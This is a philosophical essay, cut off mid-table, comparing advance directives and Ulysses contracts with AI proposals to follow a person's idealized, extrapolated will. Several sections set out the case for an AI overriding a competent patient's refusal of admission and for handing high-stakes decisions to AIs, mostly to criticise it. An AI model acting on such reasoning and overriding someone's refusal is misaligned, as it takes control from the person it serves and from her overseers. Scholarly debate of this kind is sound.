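# Actual past consent and deference to a hypothetical idealized self

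## Advance directives, Ulysses contracts and the idealized self

An advance directive is a document in which a person states which medical treatment to give or withhold if she later loses the ability to decide for herself. A Ulysses contract is a stricter advance directive, used mainly in psychiatry, in which she instructs doctors to carry out her choice even if she later objects. With either document, her earlier choice can prevail over what she wants now.

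Some people who think about the goals of advanced AI want it to serve what we would want if we were better informed and more reflective. They cite advance directives and Ulysses contracts as precedents for overriding what we actually ask for when the two differ. The comparison is obviously weak in one respect, because a directive rests on consent that an identifiable person gave earlier, while the better-informed version of a person is imaginary and can supply only hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent is consent that the real person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. People disagree about how much this difference matters. Medical practice is also less uniform than the comparison suggests.

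### Who makes a directive, and when it takes effect

To make an advance directive, a person needs decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate a decision well enough for lawyers and doctors to treat it as hers to make. While she has that capacity, the directive is not used, because she can say what she wants. It takes effect when she loses capacity, for instance through a stroke, delirium or dementia, and doctors face a decision it covers.

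In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked capacity when key medical decisions had to be made. Among psychiatric inpatients, the average was around 40 to 45 per cent.

Advance directives vary in legal force. Gergel and Owen (2015) explain in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that a person in England can refuse a treatment in advance, and the refusal has legal standing, although mental health legislation can override it. She can also write a non-binding statement of wishes or appoint a proxy to decide for her. Swiss law goes further. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* describes rules that require physicians to comply with a directive unless it breaks the law or they have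 reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. Outside involuntary commitment, a Swiss patient can use a directive to refuse treatment that her doctors think she needs.

### Ulysses contracts

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. A psychiatric Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, is mostly for people with bipolar or psychotic disorders. They are well for long stretches, and they know from experience what an episode does to them and that they will refuse help during the next one.

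One such person is P, a 48-year-old former electrician whose case Gergel and Owen describe. He has had about twenty hospital admissions, and during one manic episode people stripped his flat of everything, including the bed. When well, he asks to be treated at the first signs of mania, before he meets the usual threshold for compulsory treatment, and he lists the signs: fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing". Many others want something similar. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, in which 69 per cent favoured having a self-binding clause in their own directive.

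Writers disagree about what brings a Ulysses contract into force. On Gergel and Owen's model, the warning signs trigger an assessment of capacity, and compulsory treatment follows only if the person has lost it. Anyone who still has capacity can revoke the contract. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of patients with mania on a psychiatric ward had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. But those patients were already ill enough to be on a ward, and the contracts are meant to allow treatment sooner. Other writers have wanted the contract to hold whether or not the patient has lost capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* even describes the usual contract as applying when the patient is "most likely legally competent".

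The Netherlands is one of the few countries with legislation on Ulysses contracts. Patients and psychiatrists there told van Melle and colleagues that they value these contracts because they can authorize care before anyone is in danger. However, a judge has to approve compulsory care, and *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) reports that a competent patient's objection stands unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others.

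Whether a Ulysses contract requires loss of capacity before it takes effect matters for any argument that starts from these contracts. If it does, it never overrides a refusal that law and medicine would have treated as the patient's own to make. A contract without that requirement overrides such refusals and is much more controversial.

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first case report of someone using a Ulysses contract. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, completed her document in August 2021. When she began to relapse, she at first endorsed it. As the mania grew, she rejected it, said she had been depressed when she wrote it, and asked staff to follow her present wishes. Her objection was partly true, since a depressive episode had interrupted the drafting, but the document also recorded her recovery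 and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. Staff detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she said professionals should follow what she had written when well and, if necessary, override what she says when ill.

Her contract was not binding in England, where such a document can only inform the people who decide about detention, and only two of at least thirteen professionals who saw her in the crisis used it. It is also a single case, from a patient who was keen to publish her story. Still, it is a real example of the sequence on which the precedent depends, in which a person makes a choice, later refuses it, and then endorses the original choice.

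### When the patient left no instructions

Most patients never write a directive, so medicine has an order of standards for the surrogate, the person who decides on an incapacitated patient's behalf. Funer and Hempeler set it out as follows:

1. **Expressed wishes.** If the patient said what she wanted, in a directive or in conversations about future care, follow that.
2. **Substituted judgment.** If she did not, make the decision she would have made if competent, going by her values, her past choices and what she said on related matters.
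3. **Best interests.** If she never had capacity, or nobody knows anything of her values, choose what would benefit her most, by the measure of what a reasonable person would prefer.

Substituted judgment is difficult. In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, surrogates misjudged their relatives' preferences about a third of the time in hypothetical scenarios. Preference predictors are statistical or AI models meant to reduce such errors by estimating which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Early proposals used survey data about similar people, while a more recent one would train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and health records. Funer and Hempeler classify the model's output as substituted judgment and rank it below anything the patient actually said, however accurate the model is.

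Medicine already acts on a modest kind of hypothetical consent. Under substituted judgment, a surrogate is meant to choose what the patient would choose if her capacity were restored, not what she would choose if she were also wiser. If she had always been stubborn about hospitals, the surrogate is not supposed to correct for that.

### Extrapolated volition

The AI proposal changes much more about the person. Its best-known source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay written for the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Giving him box A because he asked for it would not really help him.

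Extrapolated volition generalizes from the box example. It is what a person would want if she "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the person she wishes she were. The last condition involves more than correcting factual mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect others. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Fred would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. In principle, an AI would use a detailed model of Fred's mind to estimate what he would think after learning more, reflecting for a year, or growing up for another fifty years.

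A later account of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sorts the changes to an individual into three directions:

- **More knowledge.** A friend asks you for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade, because that is what she would ask for if she could see the shelf.
- **More arguments considered.** Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society.
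- **More self-knowledge and self-control.** A campaigner against green shoes, shown a printout of his own emotions, might discover that he is mostly bitter towards the people who wear them, and change his mind.

The resulting imagined person is the idealized self. The idealization conditions are the stipulations that define her, such as what she knows, how long she reflects and which traits stay fixed.

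Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind cohere, whereas the comparison with medical directives concerns one person and her own idealized self. He also grades extrapolations by distance. At short distance, the real person would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument first, and at long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. The lemonade example is at short distance, but most of the interesting uses of an idealized self are at medium or long distance.

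### The argument from precedent

Yudkowsky reaches extrapolated volition by asking what it is to help someone, and medical law plays no part in his reasoning. The argument from precedent is a separate route to a similar place:

1. We rightly follow an advance directive against a person's present wish.
2. We do so because the directive expresses the judgment of a self who was better placed to decide. *(The disanalogy enters here.)*
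3. A person's idealized self is better placed still.
4. So an AI may follow the idealized self against the person's present wish.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, since the idealization conditions stipulate most of it, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. When Jessica wrote her document, she could think more clearly than in mania, and she also decided what should happen to her. According to premise 2, the document's authority comes entirely from her clearer thinking. If it comes instead from her decision, or from both together, then an idealized self who thinks even more clearly but has decided nothing does not have that authority.

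Premise 2 has some support. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* argues that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes the usual test when she refuses treatment may still be less competent than she was when she signed the contract. Her greater competence at signing is then a reason to honour it, and an idealized self would presumably be more competent still. However, the paper makes this argument about people who had actually signed a contract.

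The Swiss rule counts against premise 2 because it requires only that a directive reflect the writer's free will and current wishes, not that she chose well. A foolish refusal can therefore be binding, which would be odd if directives drew their force from good judgment alone. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, say that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". They mean that writing a directive is making a choice, not just giving evidence of the patient's preferences.

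Premise 1 also needs a qualification, because the uncontroversial precedents concern people who lack capacity. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain implants, states the general medical position that a directive does not ordinarily bind a presently competent person who has changed her mind. The conclusion, however, refers to a "present wish" without limiting it to people who lack capacity.

### One example in three versions

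An invented case separates these issues. A woman has bipolar disorder, and her past episodes have cost her a job and most of her savings. In each version a hospital admission would in fact do her good, she says no to it, and any AI involved computes correctly. (If the AI could be wrong, the example would mix the question of authority with the question of error.)

While well, the patient signed a Ulysses contract asking to be admitted to hospital when certain signs appear. They have now appeared, she has lost capacity, and she refuses to go.

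In the unsigned case, she is in the same episode and refuses in the same words, but she never signed anything. An AI that has studied her records and messages infers that she would want admission if she could think clearly.

**The refusing case.** The patient is well and has signed nothing. The AI expects an episode within weeks and recommends a short admission now. She listens to its reasons and refuses. The AI predicts that her idealized self, who has thought through every past episode and does not care what her colleagues will say, would accept.

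| | Signed | Unsigned | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has capacity now? | No | No | Yes |
| Consented earlier? | Yes | No | No |
| Basis for admission | Her own contract | What she would want with capacity | What her idealized self would accept |

The patient's illness, her refusal and the benefit of admission are the same in the signed and unsigned cases. Only her consent differs, so comparing the cases is a clean test of premise 2. Someone who thinks the contract mattered as evidence of what she wants should accept the AI's computation in its place, since by assumption it is equally good evidence. But anyone who thinks that signing gave the doctors a permission they would otherwise lack will conclude that they lack it in the unsigned case. That person might still favour admission there, on grounds of substituted judgment or best interests, but could not say that she had agreed to it.

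Nobody consented in either the unsigned case or the refusing case, but only in the refusing case does the person overridden have capacity. In the unsigned case, the AI can stop once it has worked out what she would say if she regained capacity. In the refusing case, she has already used her capacity to refuse, so the AI has to keep improving its hypothetical version of her until that version gives a different answer.

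Yudkowsky would not let another human being do this. Between people, he writes, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He does not extend that rule to a very powerful AI, which he pictures as a genie. If the genie explained to Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred ordered it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would not call that helping Fred. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. But the wish he has in mind is deadly, and much less is at stake when a woman turns down a short hospital stay. The medical precedents also help less with the refusing case than they first appear to. If this woman had signed a contract last year and changed her mind today, while well, most doctors would follow today's answer.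 Anyone who wants to override her because of a computation has to explain why it should count for more than a contract she signed herself.

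## The case that the precedents support following an idealized self

Supporters of following an idealized self can admit that the idealized self has signed nothing, because they think a directive's force never came from the signature. To defend that view, they need to explain why a person's earlier will ever overrides her later one. Usually the later one should prevail. If a diner orders fish and then asks for soup instead, the waiter should bring soup.

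In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust. He is their captain both when he orders them to keep him tied up and when he begs for release, and by the time he begs he has heard the Sirens' song.

### Why an earlier will can defeat a later one

In *Binding the Self* (*Ethics*, 2023), Franklin-Hall argues that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will at the time expresses the values that are still attributable to her later, and expresses them better than her later will does.

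Suppose the patient in the signed case values her job and her savings. If she still holds those values during the episode, and admission would protect them, then her contract reflects them better than her refusal does. The contract meets the condition however sincere her refusal is.

A lot depends on which values are still a person's own. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, gives an answer for people with dementia. Normally someone's current values replace her old ones, because we treat them as her revision of what she used to think. But that makes sense only if she is answerable for the change. To be answerable, she must still be able to understand and appreciate why she held the old value, so that we could sensibly ask her why she gave it up.

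Franklin-Hall imagines Don, who wanted to be a bachelor all his life and is now happily married with a child. His old view seems alien, but he can still see its appeal, so he has revised it and it no longer counts. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, used to think that privacy and propriety were essential to dignity. He now walks around his care home half undressed and doesn't seem to mind. If he can no longer appreciate why privacy mattered, he hasn't changed his mind about it, and the old value is still his.

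Mania is a harder case for this test than advanced dementia. A manic patient may still be able to say why she cared about her savings. The test supports her contract only if she has lost the ability to appreciate that reason, even if she can recite it.

Some legal scholars are more suspicious of earlier wills. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, objects that we revise our values continuously, so a long-term commitment can serve old values at the expense of new ones. According to Matsumura's *Binding Future Selves*, courts have declined to enforce some agreements between intimates because they think the later self deserves protection from the earlier self's choices. Supporters of the idealized self can welcome both points. Franklin-Hall's condition already lets the later will override the earlier one when a person has really revised her values. If the earlier will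 prevails only when it fits her values better, its authority seems to come entirely from that fit.

### Enforcing a contract against a competent patient

Harriet Standing and Rob Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* (2019), argue that doctors should sometimes enforce a contract even against a patient who still passes the usual test of capacity (which they call competence). They focus on *spiralling*, the stage when warning signs have appeared but the full relapse hasn't. Prompt treatment then may prevent the relapse, but many spiralling patients still pass the test, so a doctor who waits for them to fail it may wait too long.

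They give four arguments, meant to be weighed together. The first is that competence comes in degrees, and a patient may have been more competent when she signed the contract than when she refuses. Doctors could compare her competence on the two occasions directly. Or they could keep a pass mark for competence but raise it for anyone who has a contract, because the right pass mark depends on what is at stake, and this patient is contradicting her own careful plan.

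Standing and Lawlor also ask what matters most to the patient, drawing on the surgeon Atul Gawande, who says that doctors treating dying people concentrate on prolonging life and overlook what makes it meaningful, such as relationships or principles. They think that when two competent decisions by the same patient conflict, a key question is which one fits better with what she finds meaningful.

Their third argument appeals to soft paternalism, the view that we may stop someone temporarily to find out whether she knows what she is doing. If a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and we can't warn him, we may hold him back. Once we know he is competent and understands the danger, a soft paternalist lets him go. Doctors can't always tell whether a patient has changed her mind or is relapsing, so they should treat her first and discuss the contract once she is stable, when she can cancel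 it. A competence test wouldn't tell them which it is, because even under the Sirens' spell, Ulysses could explain that everyone before him had died on the rocks and that he accepted the risk for the chance to be the first to succeed.

The last argument addresses the worry that treating someone against her wishes is normally assault, while leaving her untreated is only an omission. Standing and Lawlor agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but a father who deliberately lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers her. A spiralling patient also depends on people who have a duty to care for her, and she wrote her contract because she foresaw this, so they think that refusing to help her is a form of neglect comparable to doing harm. They admit that this argument alone shows only that both options are wrong, and that they need their other arguments to decide between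 them.

Much of this reasoning would apply to a patient who had signed nothing. An idealized self is more competent than any real signer and, if the AI computes correctly, its choice fits what the patient finds meaningful. The man at the bridge hasn't signed anything either. Only the higher pass mark and part of the charge of neglect depend on a contract. However, soft paternalism doesn't support following the idealized self in the refusing case. That patient is well and has listened to the AI's reasons, so she is like a man who knows that the bridge is damaged.

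### Whether the signature is only evidence

Supporters can argue that if the only reason to follow a person's past consent is that it fits her values, her signature is just evidence of that fit. An AI could then rely on other evidence, such as years of messages in which she regrets her last episode.

But Franklin-Hall states a condition on contracts that people actually make. "Only insofar as" introduces a requirement, and meeting a requirement may not be enough. A cheque is good only if there is money in the account, but nobody gets the money until someone writes the cheque. He describes the signer of a Ulysses contract as later trying to withdraw an authorization, and in the unsigned case the patient never gave one.

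Supporters can reasonably reply that Franklin-Hall's explanation also applies to the unsigned case. He argues that the later refusal lacks its usual authority because it expresses the person's values badly. The refusal in the unsigned case expresses her values just as badly, so if he is right, the main obstacle to admitting her is gone even without a contract. Whoever admits her still needs a positive justification, but in medicine, substituted judgment can provide one for an incapacitated patient.

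The inference is weaker in the refusing case. The patient is answerable for all of her values, including her concern about what her colleagues will say, which her idealized self lacks. The idealized self may therefore express her values less accurately than her own refusal does. If so, Franklin-Hall's condition would count against following the idealized self.

Standing and Lawlor's safeguards would let a patient sign a contract only if she has relapsed before, and only for a treatment she has tried and found effective. Those rules make sense if the signature is evidence, since they ensure that she knows what she is asking for. But the safeguards also require her to initiate the contract herself, and they let her end it when she is well by making an appointment to cancel. By contrast, an AI that follows a prediction about her idealized self would treat her disagreement only as more data.

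### Every directive needs interpretation

A different argument starts from how doctors interpret the directives people actually sign, since no directive can foresee everything. Suppose the contract in the signed case names a hospital that has since closed and a drug to which the patient has become allergic. Her doctors would still use the contract, but they would ask what she would have written if she had known about these changes, which is already a question about a better-informed version of her.

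Franklin-Hall's work on dementia takes this much further. A woman who hated the idea of dependence in her sixties might find it tolerable in her nineties. People may also be too gloomy or too cheerful about what life with dementia will be like, and he thinks we should discount values that rest on mistaken predictions. When old values conflict with new ones, he suggests imagining the patient as she was just before she became ill. We let her observe her present self and sympathize with its priorities, then tell her that she is about to take its place and ask what she would want. This imagined patient can compare her old and new values in a way that neither real one can, because the healthy woman didn't know what dementia was like and the ill woman can no longer understand some of her old values. She is an idealized self, which Franklin-Hall proposes without considering AI.

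Supporters can argue that extrapolated volition differs from these precedents only in degree. Filling a gap in a contract, making a substituted judgment and consulting Franklin-Hall's imagined patient all require someone to work out what a person would want in circumstances that never arose. Extrapolated volition involves the same task with bigger changes to the person, so anyone who accepts the smaller changes should be able to say where the bigger ones become illegitimate.

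This is a fair demand, but two things can differ even when the line between them is hard to draw. Doctors who replace the drug are carrying out a plan the patient made. Franklin-Hall uses his imagined patient only to judge what is in the real patient's interests. He leaves aside a person's sovereignty over her own life, and he says he isn't offering an account of what anyone should do all things considered. The refusing case has no gap to fill, because the AI asked the patient about this particular admission and she answered.

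### Lemonade and the ancient Greeks

Yudkowsky's examples suggest that any decent help involves some extrapolation. In the lemonade case, a friend asks for orange juice, and you bring her lemonade because there is no orange juice in the refrigerator. Arbital adds a version in which there is orange juice but it is poisonous, and she isn't trying to poison herself, so bringing her what she asked for would be a terrible way to help.

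Both versions show that people usually ask for things as a means to some other goal, and that a helper who knows more should pay attention to that goal. They show less about who has the final say. The friend hasn't refused lemonade, and she can hand it back if she doesn't want it. The poisoned juice is closer to an override, but it resembles the damaged bridge because she will presumably agree as soon as you tell her about the poison. Neither version involves a person who has heard the facts and still says no. Arbital also accepts that a helper can go too far in improving on people's choices. One of its examples of unhelpful behaviour is giving vegetarians pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them.

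The ancient Greeks case involves much bigger changes. If the Greeks had built a superintelligence and had to tell it what to aim for, they might have chosen glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to do what is right wouldn't have helped, because they would have had to say how to compute that. Letting its goals change at random wouldn't have been progress either. Arbital's solution is to specify which kinds of change count as improvements, such as those that come from learning new facts. The Greeks could then have asked for whatever they would want after such changes, without knowing what that would be.

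This is a good argument against having a powerful AI enforce people's current wishes forever. If you have changed your mind about important things before, you have a reason to leave room to do it again. But an AI could leave that room by letting the Greeks change their minds at their own speed. Arbital warns that people left to themselves might accidentally ruin things, for instance by blissing themselves out while trying to modify their brains. That is a reason for an AI to protect people from disasters, which is a much smaller job than acting on everything their idealized selves would want. The Greeks' instruction would also have bound later generations who never agreed to it, whereas the woman in the refusing case is deciding about her own hospital stay.

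### Consent that oppression has shaped

Actual consent is less straightforward than critics of the idealized self often assume when they contrast the two. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the view that consent is both extremely important and suspicious. One of his examples is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, and in the hardest version of the case she identifies with the preference completely.

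Her preference is an example of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has adjusted to fit what she can get. Some adaptive preferences are fairly innocent. Enoch also imagines a teenager who realizes she will never be a great composer and persuades herself that she would rather do philosophy. She may be somewhat irrational, but he doesn't think this makes her preference any less her own. The hungry woman's preference does lack some autonomy, in his view, because injustice shaped it. We couldn't discover this by looking for a conflict among her desires, since oppression this deep may leave none.

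The philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops a related idea in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a September 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Suppose a host offers a guest an ornament because her family punished her, as a child, whenever she wanted anything for herself. She really does want the guest to have it, but Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong for the guest to take it. He says something similar about a patient who agrees to very risky surgery because everyone around her has taught her that only productive lives have value. Unjust pressure leaves the host little room to form her own preferences, and it deprives the patient of other ways of thinking.

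Supporters conclude that we need some idealization even when someone has actually consented. Before relying on her consent, we have to decide whether it counts, and this seems to mean asking what she would have wanted if she had not been oppressed. If so, even a signed contract needs checking against a hypothetical self, so critics can't reject hypothetical selves altogether.

But Enoch diagnoses the problem by asking whether injustice caused the preference, and Pettigrew by asking how injustice caused it. Neither consults an idealized self. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Holt never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from society and a partner. Paying close attention to the child changes what Holt values, and if Holt later agrees to have another, Pettigrew considers the consent fully effective. An idealized Holt who had never faced the pressure would probably have stayed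 childless and might not want a child now. So if we deferred to a self who had never faced the injustice, we could reject valid consent.

Defective consent takes away a permission, so in the ornament example the guest should leave the ornament where it is. This doesn't help the argument from precedent, which has to supply a permission. The point about oppression could help more when the defective choice is a refusal. Even then, Enoch holds that a person whose preference is adaptive can keep her sovereignty, meaning her final say over a matter. Taking the preference less seriously because it is adaptive can be an attack on her sovereignty.

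### What a wiser self gives you reason to do

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a much larger role for idealized wants. The author, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. One objection is that such AIs would pursue things that seem alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective, and that if you know you would be motivated to bring something about if you were wiser and more reflective, you have a reason to do it.

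The essay proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AIs should act as a sort of parliament of the moral theories that ideally reflective humans would hold. A theory that half of these humans would accept gets half the seats. A great deal would then depend on hypothetical choices.

The claim about reasons is plausible. If the patient in the refusing case learned that she would accept admission after thinking through every past episode, she would be unwise to ignore it. She might go over the episodes again or talk to her doctor. But a reason for her to go into hospital doesn't entitle someone else to put her there. Many smokers have a reason to quit because they know that wiser versions of themselves would, but their neighbours still aren't allowed to confiscate their cigarettes.

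Bentham's Bulldog answers the question of licence with a different argument: on a number of plausible views, a system of decision-making is desirable because of the quality of its decisions, regardless of whether people have a democratic say in them. Someone who accepts such a view can justify a handoff by its results and doesn't need advance directives as a precedent. Otherwise, one still has to explain what entitles an AI to act on the patient after she has refused.

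## The case that only a choice someone actually made can authorize

On a rival view, nobody acts with a person's permission unless she gave it, so what her idealized self would say can't replace what she actually said. The best-known argument for this comes from political philosophy. John Rawls had argued that the principles of justice are those people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, class or religion. In *The Original Position*, Ronald Dworkin (1973) asked why this should matter to real people, who never made that choice. He wrote that if a group had actually agreed in advance how to settle its disputes, the agreement would be a powerful argument for settling them that way, but that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

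In one of Dworkin's examples, a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and he would have sold it for $100 if anyone had offered that much. On Tuesday he finds out what it is worth. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

Reversing the example doesn't seem to help a supporter of the idealized self who objects that the hypothetical seller here knows less than the real one. Suppose a collector offers a fair price and the owner refuses because he wrongly thinks the painting is a Vermeer. A better-informed owner would sell, but the collector still can't take the painting and leave the money.

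Dworkin does allow hypothetical agreements a use. Two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is winning. The first might naturally tell him that he would have agreed to throw it in if the question had come up before the game. Dworkin thinks this is just a way of saying that throwing the hand in is obviously fair, which the first player could say without mentioning an agreement. In the same way, "your idealized self would accept admission" may be a vivid way of telling the patient who refused admission that it would do her good. Her doctor could tell her that without mentioning an idealized self, and she has already listened to the reasons and said no.

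### Consent as a power

The usual explanation of why hypothetical consent doesn't bind anyone is that consent is a person's power to change what others may do to her. Demaree-Cotton (2020), in *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, calls valid consent "morally transformative" because it keeps a medical exam from being assault and entering someone's home from being trespass. A power has its effect only when someone uses it. If a citizen stays home on election day, officials can't count the vote she would have cast, even if the whole town knows which party she supports.

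People can also use a power badly. Someone who sells her house too cheaply has still sold it. If consent works like this, then as long as a person has the capacity to decide, reasoning well makes her decision wiser but gives it no more authority. That would count against premise 2 of the argument from precedent, which says that we follow a directive because its writer was better placed to judge.

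Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether ordinary people think about consent in this way. In the first of three studies, which used cases about sex, medicine and police entry, they distinguished having the capacity to decide autonomously from using it, which philosophers often treat as the same. Participants were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity, but not when she had it and decided nonautonomously. The second study described specific incapacities concretely and found the same pattern, even when the person's decision was irrational and inconsistent with her values.

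In the third study, whether participants judged the consent valid affected what they thought other people had a right or a duty to do, even when the act was morally wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that the capacity to decide autonomously gives consent its authority, while the quality of the decision bears on whether the act is wrong. An example might be a surgeon who performs a pointless operation on a vain but competent patient, which is wrong but isn't assault.

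These results fit the view that consent is a power, and they count against premise 2 as an account of how most people think, though they don't prove that most people are right. They also concern people who said yes, while the patient in the refusing case said no. Still, if a foolish choice can give permission, it would be strange if one couldn't also withhold it. The results don't support upholding the refusal in the signed case, because that patient has lost capacity.

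### What a perfect prediction leaves out

Buchanan and Brock apply the same idea to medicine when they claim that directives are performative. Signing one is an act, like telling a manager "I resign". In another passage that Funer and Hempeler quote, Buchanan and Brock describe a competent patient's informed choice as "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference", and they give evidence of a preference less moral weight than evidence of a deliberate choice.

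The difference matters most when a directive conflicts with an accurate prediction. Suppose the contract in the signed case allows the hospital to keep the patient for up to three weeks. An AI correctly predicts that if she had looked at the contract again last month, she would have changed the limit to two. If the contract is only evidence of what she wants, the prediction is better evidence, and the limit is now two weeks. If her signing the contract is what authorizes the hospital to keep her, the limit is still three weeks because she never changed it. We normally treat wills in the second way, and a court doesn't usually rewrite one because the person who made it had been planning to change it.

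In the unsigned case, no document conflicts with the AI's answer. The AI can predict exactly what the patient would have signed, down to the number of weeks, but she still hasn't signed it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper about using such tools for children, divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a claim that the ethical choice is to do the same. A perfectly accurate prediction answers the question, but it doesn't establish that following the prediction is the ethical choice.

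Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking directives above even highly accurate predictions. The epistemic reason is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed and expressed, while a prediction is an inference about what she probably prefers. The normative reason, which they take from Buchanan and Brock, is that writing a directive is an act of self-determination.

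The epistemic reason is a much weaker argument against following an idealized self than the normative one. Funer and Hempeler themselves say that directives are often vague or don't fit the decision at hand. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who want to build a predictor trained on a patient's own data, add in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a directive may be many years old. A good enough predictor could be better evidence than such a directive, and in the three versions of the hospital example the AI makes no mistakes, so only the normative reason is left.

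It also explains why it matters to show people a predictor's forecast while they still have capacity, as Funer and Hempeler suggest, so that they can accept, change or reject it. One tool they describe would tell a person what percentage of people similar to her would want resuscitation, given a certain chance of survival. If she accepts the forecast, the resulting directive may match word for word what an AI would have inferred after she fell ill, but she will have chosen it herself.

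Most people will probably never make such a choice in advance. As Earp and colleagues point out, decades of campaigns for advance care planning have had limited success. They also cite a literature review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life treatment decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Anyone who thinks only actual choices can authorize has to accept that many patients have authorized very little. Funer and Hempeler accept this and allow that predictors could be useful for those patients.

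### Why we let people choose

Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, ask whether the reasons for respecting a patient's actual choice also apply to substituted judgment, in which a surrogate does what the patient would have chosen. Leaving aside whether the word "autonomy" covers hypothetical decisions, they identify six possible reasons for letting competent people make their own choices. They think none of these applies to substituted judgment without further argument.

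The simplest argument for respecting people's choices is that it feels good to make your own decisions and bad when others force things on you. A patient in a permanent vegetative state feels neither. A patient with dementia may well feel coerced, but that depends on whether people go along with what she wants now, which may have nothing to do with what she would want if she were competent. A surrogate who cared about her sense of control would usually follow her present wishes. Some patients recover and are glad that the surrogate decided as they would have. Broström and Johansson count this as a separate argument, since it appeals to the patient's later approval rather than the pleasure of choosing.

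We also let people choose so that they get better at choosing, as parents do with small children. Patients who will never regain capacity can't benefit in this way. A patient made incompetent by heavy medication will regain capacity when the drugs wear off, whether or not her surrogate guessed correctly.

A more important reason is that people tend to be the best judges of their own interests. Broström and Johansson stress that this means the best *available* judges. An omniscient being would judge better, but we can't ask one, whereas we can ask the patient. Once she is incompetent, somebody else has to work out what she would say, which may be no easier than working out directly what would be good for her.

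They admit that this difficulty is practical, and an AI that computes correctly would remove it. The idealized self would then be an available judge, and a better one than the patient, so this reason still applies to the idealized self. But on this reasoning, the patient's choices matter only as a means of promoting her interests. Anyone who relies on it is acting for her good and must still explain why that is enough when she objects.

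Another possible reason is responsibility, since being answerable for your decisions may be one of the good things about running your own life. But nobody becomes responsible for a decision merely because she would have made it. The surrogate who made it is responsible. Broström and Johansson also consider whether substituted judgment might at least take some responsibility off the surrogate. They find it mysterious how it could, because the patient can't take on that responsibility and it doesn't just vanish.

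Some people think deciding for yourself is part of a good life, whatever the outcome. Broström and Johansson reply that nobody has shown that acting on a hypothetical decision has the same value, and they give a reason to doubt that it does. When a doctor doesn't bother to ask a competent patient and does exactly what she would have chosen, this looks like paternalism, which most people take to be the opposite of respecting her autonomy. If following a hypothetical choice had the same kind of value, only less of it, we would expect the doctor to have shown her some respect, though less than he should have.

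The last reason comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who thinks we must respect competent people's choices, whether or not doing so benefits them, because they have the authority as free and rational persons to demand this respect. The patients for whom surrogates decide can't make demands with that authority, and some can't make demands at all. Broström and Johansson leave open whether Darwall could extend his account to these patients, but doing so would take a further argument.

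They discuss only substituted judgment at length. The table also applies their list to signed directives and idealized selves, and the conclusions about those two come from this reference.

| Reason to let her choose | Signed directive | Substituted judgment | Idealized self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in control feels good | When she signs, not when doctors enforce it against her objection | No | No |
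| Choosing develops her autonomy | Slightly, while she is drafting it | No | No |
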